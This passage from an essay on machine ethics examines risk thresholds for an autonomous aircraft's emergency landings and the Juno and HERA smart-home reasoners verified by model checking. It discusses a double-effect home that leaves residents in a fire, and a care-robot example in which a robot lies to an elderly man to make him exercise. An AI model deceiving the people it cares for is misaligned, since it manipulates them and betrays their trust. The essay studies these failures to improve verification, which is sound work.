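| Threshold | Labelled as a risk to people | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | A and B | B |
| 5 percent | B only | A |
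| 10 percent | Neither | B |

With the low threshold, the plans tie on harm to people, so the agent rejects A because of the damage to the aircraft. Raising the threshold to 5 percent makes the agent choose A, and raising it to 10 percent makes it reject A again. At the low and 10 percent thresholds, the agent accepts four times the risk to people to protect an aircraft with nobody on board.

Small risks can also add up unnoticed. If a landing involved ten independent 4 percent risks of hitting someone, the overall chance of hitting someone would be about 34 percent. A planner that tested each risk separately against the 5 percent threshold would label none of them.

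Kolker and colleagues discuss thresholds as a way to make strict moral rules workable, since forbidding every action that might break one would forbid too much. They note that the right threshold is open to debate, and warn that raising it when the benefits are larger could turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

The other repair keeps the ranks and replaces the number of breaches at each rank with the expected number:

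*E*(*p*, *r*) = Σ *P*(*p* breaches *c*), over the concerns *c* of rank *r*

The agent would compare these totals in order, starting with the worst rank. It would choose the 1 percent landing over the 90 percent one, and A over B, without anyone having to decide how many bent wings are as bad as an injury. Except in exact ties, it would make the same choices as the library program with one utility class for each rank. The totals could also include the number of people at risk, which the current labels leave out.

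This repair has the same drawback as precise estimates of damage. A landing with a 1.0 percent chance of hitting someone would beat one with a 1.1 percent chance, even if the first was certain to black out a town. Kolker and colleagues admit that utility classes have this problem, because an outcome in a higher class takes priority however small its chance. Their example is giving up a free apple every day for a tiny chance of the holiday.

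Treating small differences as ties would help, but it could produce a circular ranking, because A may be close to B and B close to C while A and C are far apart. Fixed bands of probability avoid this problem but require several thresholds instead of one. Even so, sorting expected harm into fairly broad bands seems better than using a single threshold, because the agent would still distinguish between two very different risks when both are above 5 percent or both are below it.

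Hansson would object that expected utility suits large numbers of similar cases. If seat belts cut a country's expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, chance largely evens out and the calculation is a good guide. Chance can't even out like this in a single emergency landing. But people write the aircraft's policy once, for every emergency a whole fleet might have, which is somewhat closer to the seat belt case.

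Hansson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that adding up risks ignores who bears them. He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though this right can be overridden. Drivers can accept the danger from other cars because they gain from the same system. Someone in a field may gain nothing from the aircraft overhead, and neither repair accounts for that.

### Limits and later work

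All these methods need someone to supply probabilities. In the library example, the researchers wrote the branches themselves and left planning to future work. Even a computed figure can mislead, as PRISM's did in the case of the robots and the hole.

Kolker and colleagues list several other limits. Combining incompatible theories may produce a choice that is the "worst of both worlds". The program treats utilities as known, but they are uncertain because the value of a holiday, for example, depends on a person's circumstances. Searching all the branches may also take too long. The program does not properly assess consequences partway through a branch, such as unhappiness that somebody compensates for before the branch ends, whereas Hansson wanted the judgement to cover the whole course of events.

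Kolker lists a 2024 paper by the same four researchers on applying ethical decision-making to space missions. He also argues that a machine should consider its future decisions instead of choosing the best immediate action each time. Choosing only the best immediate action can make a machine hesitate, as the e-puck did between two people.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, the 2025 framework that ranks moral theories, is the same group's attempt at such planning. It models a problem as a series of states in which each action leads to the next state with some probability, and it uses hypothetical retrospection to compare whole courses of action. The researchers tested it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The method is so far practical only for small problems because the computation can grow exponentially, and an aircraft running out of fuel would need an answer much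 faster.

Another group's preprint, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), applies fuzzy logic to ethical decisions based on risk. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, so a landing could count as partly "dangerous to people". That might smooth out the sudden jump at a threshold, but someone would still have to decide how dangerous a 5 percent chance is.

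## The smart home that would not evacuate: checking that the encoded ethics are the intended ones

All these methods depend on values that people enter beforehand, such as ranks, utilities or thresholds. But the right values can change with the situation. For example, people need light in the evening but not while asleep. So the 2013 aircraft agent has a separate ranking for each context. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the agent is always in exactly one context and that its designers know every context in advance.

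### When contexts overlap or nobody foresaw them

If two contexts can apply at once, the ranking develops gaps. The aircraft's own scenarios provide a case. Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel and also meets an intruder:

| Concern | Rank when avoiding a collision | Rank when low on fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 500-foot rule | 2 | 2 |
| Objects on the ground | 3 | 3 |
| Other aircraft | 4 | Not listed |
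| Critical infrastructure | Not listed | 4 |

The two rankings agree wherever they overlap, but nobody has compared hitting an aircraft with damaging a power line. An agent that merged the numbers would treat the two outcomes as equally bad, which few people would accept.

The 2013 paper's example of overlapping contexts leaves two concerns unranked in the same way. Dennis and colleagues note that the combined policy would be a preorder, in which some pairs have no order. The agent would need an extra rule for those pairs, and the researchers left that rule to future work.

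Under the proposal, a software agent representing a context that nobody foresaw would supply the substantive concerns, while the aircraft kept its order of priority private. This works only if that agent and the aircraft understand the formal concerns in the same way. If a farm's agent listed cattle as property, the aircraft would treat hitting a cow as the least serious kind of breach.

### How Juno changes its encoding

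*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, an ethical reasoner that updates its values, called the *ethical encoding*, when the context changes. A separate decision procedure applies an ethical theory to the encoding and returns the permissible actions. Each context has a guard (a condition that is true in that context) and an update (a change to part of the encoding).

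Their first example is a home that checks every ten minutes whether to switch off a light. Having the light off is worth 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, and 0 at night. The home switches the light off if the total is above zero:

| Context | Effect of switching off | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Saves electricity, people can still see | 1 | Switch off |
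| Evening | Saves electricity, people cannot see | 1 − 10 = −9 | Leave on |
| Night | Saves electricity, nobody needs to see | 1 + 0 = 1 | Switch off |

At each cycle, Juno resets to a default encoding and applies the update of every context whose guard is true, so the evening's values don't carry over into the night. When no guard is true, Juno uses the defaults, whereas the aircraft agent has no ranking in a context that nobody listed. The default values may still be wrong for the new situation.

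Several updates can apply at once only if they never give different values to the same thing. Suppose the night context sets the value of being able to see to 0, and somebody adds a fire context that sets it to 20. A fire can happen at night, so Juno's rules do not allow this pair. The designer would have to decide which value should apply, for example by changing the night context's guard to "night and no fire". Juno does not resolve such conflicts itself, and Dennis and colleagues leave that problem open.

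Juno's decision procedures come from HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), an earlier system built to judge the same action by several ethical theories (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017, *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*). The 2021 tests used two of these procedures in a home that can turn on lights, start a games console or evacuate the residents. The utilitarian procedure picks the action with the highest total utility, and the Kantian procedure forbids using a person merely as a means.

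The utilitarian and Kantian versions of the home act differently when the children are noisy. If a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian home starts the console to keep the children quiet. The Kantian home does not, because that would use the children only as a means to the parent's peace. It does start the console if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, because the children benefit from those. However, the Kantian test can only rule actions out, not rank the ones it permits. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, so the researchers used the utilitarian procedure to choose among the permitted actions.

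They then checked one safety property with AJPF, for every combination and sequence of contexts:

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

Here D means that the agent has attempted an action. Whenever the home believes there is a fire, it must eventually attempt an evacuation. Both versions passed.

### A fire after dark

A third version, based on the doctrine of double effect, failed to evacuate. The researchers could not agree how to fix it and left it out of the 2021 paper. Dennis and Fisher published a simplified account of it in 2024.

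There is a fire and it is dark. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses resources, and people being safe is worth 10. Everything else has no stated value, which is taken here as 0. The causal chain is:

turn on lights → lights on → people can see → people leave → people are safe

The step from seeing to leaving also requires an evacuation attempt. The four options therefore turn out as follows:

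| Option | Result | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | People stay in danger | 0 |
| Only attempt an evacuation | Nobody can see to leave | 0 |
| Only turn on the lights | People can see but stay in danger | −1 |
| Do both | People leave and are safe | −1 + 10 = 9 |

Doing both is clearly best. Under the doctrine, though, an option must meet five conditions. Let *u* be utility, and let *x* ⇝ *y* mean that *x* is a cause of *y*:

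1. The action itself is not bad: *u*(*a*) ≥ 0.
2. No intended consequence is bad: *u*(*c*) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence *c*.
3. At least one intended consequence is good: *u*(*c*) > 0 for some intended *c*.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one: there are no *x* and *y* with *x* ⇝ *y*, *u*(*x*) < 0 and *u*(*y*) > 0.
5. The consequences are good overall: Σ *u*(*c*) > 0.

The program counts one thing as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. In the rescue, if the lights were off, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. Having the lights on is therefore a cause of their safety. It also has a utility of −1, so it is a bad means to a good end, which condition 4 forbids. A larger benefit would make condition 5 easier to meet, but the plan would still fail condition 4, even if safety were worth a million.

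When no action is permissible, Juno's default is to do nothing.

### The other conditions fail too

Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4, but their printed example also breaks conditions 2 and 3. It lists people leaving the house as the intended consequence of the evacuation attempt, and the lights being on as the intended consequence of turning on the lights. The lights being on has a utility of −1, so condition 2 forbids it as an intended harm. Condition 3 fails because leaving the house has no value of its own, and the one good consequence, people being safe, is not listed as intended.

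The wording of condition 2 in the 2024 paper allows a utility of zero, but its formula requires more than zero. The formula is probably a slip, since the 2017 HERA paper has "at least zero". Read literally, the 2024 formula would also reject leaving the house as an intended consequence. The 2024 formula for condition 4 is also stricter than its wording, because it forbids using a bad means even when the result is neutral.

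Dennis and Fisher say they are moving towards a repair. They would treat the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that the lights themselves cost nothing:

turn on lights → lights on → electricity used (−1)

Using electricity doesn't help anyone see, so it is a side effect and condition 4 no longer applies. But the repair does not satisfy every condition, because people's safety is still not an intended consequence. Adding it to the intentions of the evacuation attempt fixes this:

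| Condition | Printed example | Cost moved to electricity | Safety also intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not bad | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. No bad consequence intended | Broken | Met | Met |
| 3. Some good consequence intended | Broken | Broken | Met |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | Broken | Met | Met |
| 5. Good overall | Met (+9) | Met (+9) | Met (+9) |

The table treats doing both as a single option. If the program checked each action separately, turning on the lights would need a good intended consequence of its own.

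Without the change to the intentions, the home as printed would not evacuate in daylight either. The slides for Dennis's 2021 talk use different numbers but have the same problem. They give leaving the house a utility of −1, so leaving becomes a bad means to safety at any time of day. The full 2021 model avoids this because its fire context changes the utility of leaving to 0. A similar update could set the utility of the lights to 0 during a fire, but somebody would have to remember every value that needs changing. In one of the 2021 examples, being awake at night has a utility of −1, so a home that had to wake people to get them out would again be using a bad means.

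### Is a lit bulb a harm?

The HERA paper has a case with the same causal structure. A care robot tries to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in a junkyard if it fails to motivate him. His belief in the lie (−1) motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). The robot intends only his health, and conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 hold, so only condition 4 forbids the lie.

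That verdict seems reasonable, but the same reasoning about the lights is absurd. The difference is the kind of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the doctrine as a principle about morally grave harms, such as killing someone. It also notes that people may sometimes cause harm as a means to a good end, as surgeons do when they amputate a limb to save a life. Juno's encoding has no category for grave harms and counts any number below zero, so a small electricity bill triggers a rule meant for grave harms such as killing.

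Moving the negative value to a later effect does not fix the underlying problem, because the same change would also permit the lie. If a programmer gave Mr Smith's false belief a value of 0 and assigned the −1 to a later loss of trust, the loss of trust would be a side effect and the robot could lie. It is hard to say when a harm is part of the means and when it merely accompanies them, a difficulty philosophers call the *problem of closeness*. The smart home raises this problem because using electricity is almost inseparable from lighting a bulb.

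The encyclopedia also reports Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Programmers could do something similar if they move a cost after seeing a verdict they dislike. They would get the verdict they wanted, but the doctrine would no longer determine it.

Applying conditions 2 and 4 only to harms below some level, say −5, seems more faithful to the doctrine. With that threshold, and with people's safety added to the intended consequences, the house would evacuate. But the threshold would also let the robot lie, unless somebody assigned the false belief a value much worse than −1. A ranking like the aircraft's handles the fire more easily. If danger to people ranks above wasted electricity, doing both is the only option that avoids the worse breach, and the agent does not have to work out which consequence was the means.

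### Following the encoding and having the right one

The double-effect home left its residents in the burning house, as its encoding required. A proof that the program applies the five conditions correctly would have succeeded without changing that outcome.

This is why Dennis and Fisher check the rules as well as the reasoning. They usually check the reasoning by proving that the program always picks the least unethical option according to its theory. They check the rules by choosing a scenario, deciding what should happen in it and testing whether it does. They compare these two checks with the usual engineering distinction between *verification*, which means checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and *validation*, which means checking whether they built the correct system.

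Model checking can serve both purposes. The low-fuel check with named landing sites was a scenario test, and so was the check that the smart home evacuates whenever there is a fire. In her talks, Dennis also lists "sanity checking" properties, such as overriding safety concerns and legal constraints.

A scenario test is only as good as the property that people write for it. The 2021 property requires the home to attempt an evacuation, but in the 2024 example an attempt in the dark gets nobody out. A home that tried to evacuate people without ever turning on the lights would pass. A second property would catch this:

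□((B fire ∧ ¬B people_can_see) → ◇D turn_lights_on)

Whoever wrote the property would have to realise that people need light to leave, which is close to the knowledge that was missing in the first place. Still, it is easier to write down what a home should do in a fire than to foresee how five conditions will apply to a light bulb. If the property fails, whoever changed the encoding can also use the recorded run to see where the change does harm.

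### Is approval by stakeholders enough?

Some researchers would answer that the people affected should settle what the right values are. They argue that if the values are encoded explicitly, stakeholders can read them, compare them with their own and approve them. On this view, which Dennis's talks present as a challenge ("So what is there to prove?"), the system would then be correct by construction and need no further verification.

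Dennis and Fisher reply with the smart home example. A resident who read the two utilities would probably approve them, because they weight safety ten times as heavily as the cost of electricity. Each of the five conditions also sounds sensible. The failure comes from combining them, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would miss it, particularly those not trained to work out the logical consequences of a reasoning system. Translating the encoding into ordinary language would make it easier to read but would not reveal those consequences.

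*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), a poster that the same four researchers presented three years before the Juno paper, describes a home that could start a video game to keep a child quiet. Playing is bad for the child in this example, so the doctrine of double effect forbids the game as a harmful means. The researchers had already published the rule with a smart-home example, but they still did not expect it to apply to the lights. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully grasped the conditions.

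However, explicit values also made the fault possible to find. Anyone can trace it to the cost of the lights, a missing intention and the conditions that these break, and HERA's judgments record which conditions an action violates. A neural network that had learned to stay put in a fire would contain nothing so definite to correct. Dennis and colleagues argue that clear encodings make it harder to develop and deploy a deliberately unethical system, though they add that the same techniques could encode unethical behaviour.

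There is also some evidence that stating values separately reduces mistakes. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021) reports a user study in which planning and robotics experts had to make a system meet a set of moral requirements. They made fewer development errors and took less time with a method designed for such requirements than when they modified the decision-making model directly. But the study involved experts writing requirements, not residents approving them, and the remaining errors could still be serious.

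The smart home is stronger evidence against having people approve abstract rules than against seeking their approval at all. A resident who was told "if there is a fire at night, the house will do nothing" would have refused to sign, even without knowing anything about double effect. The project described on the website Machine Ethics starts with cases where people generally agree on the right action, works out which features and duties matter in them, and derives a principle that balances those duties when they conflict. People then agree on verdicts, which they can judge more easily than formulas. The method could still go wrong in a case that nobody thought to include.

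Asking for approval also raises the question of whose approval counts. Dennis and colleagues ask who gets consulted, who is left out, and when society's values should override an individual's. For example, a guest asleep in the smart home never agreed to the owner's views on electricity. On safety, the researchers answer that some properties must hold whatever the user prefers, and that a model checker can test these whenever someone changes the encoding.

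Checking the encoding matters more if a system learns its users' values over time, because nobody can approve the final encoding in advance. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that stores what it learns as explicit rules and rechecks itself against standard scenarios, which somebody would still have to choose. It would also warn people if its users' preferences seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics.

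People fix the aircraft's policy before flight, so they could approve both the ranking and the results it produces. The low-fuel scenario has only 15 combinations of available landing sites, so a person could review the chosen site for each in a few minutes. The reversed ranks in the runway listing look harmless as a column of numbers, but hardly anyone would approve them after seeing the aircraft roll towards the one with people on board.
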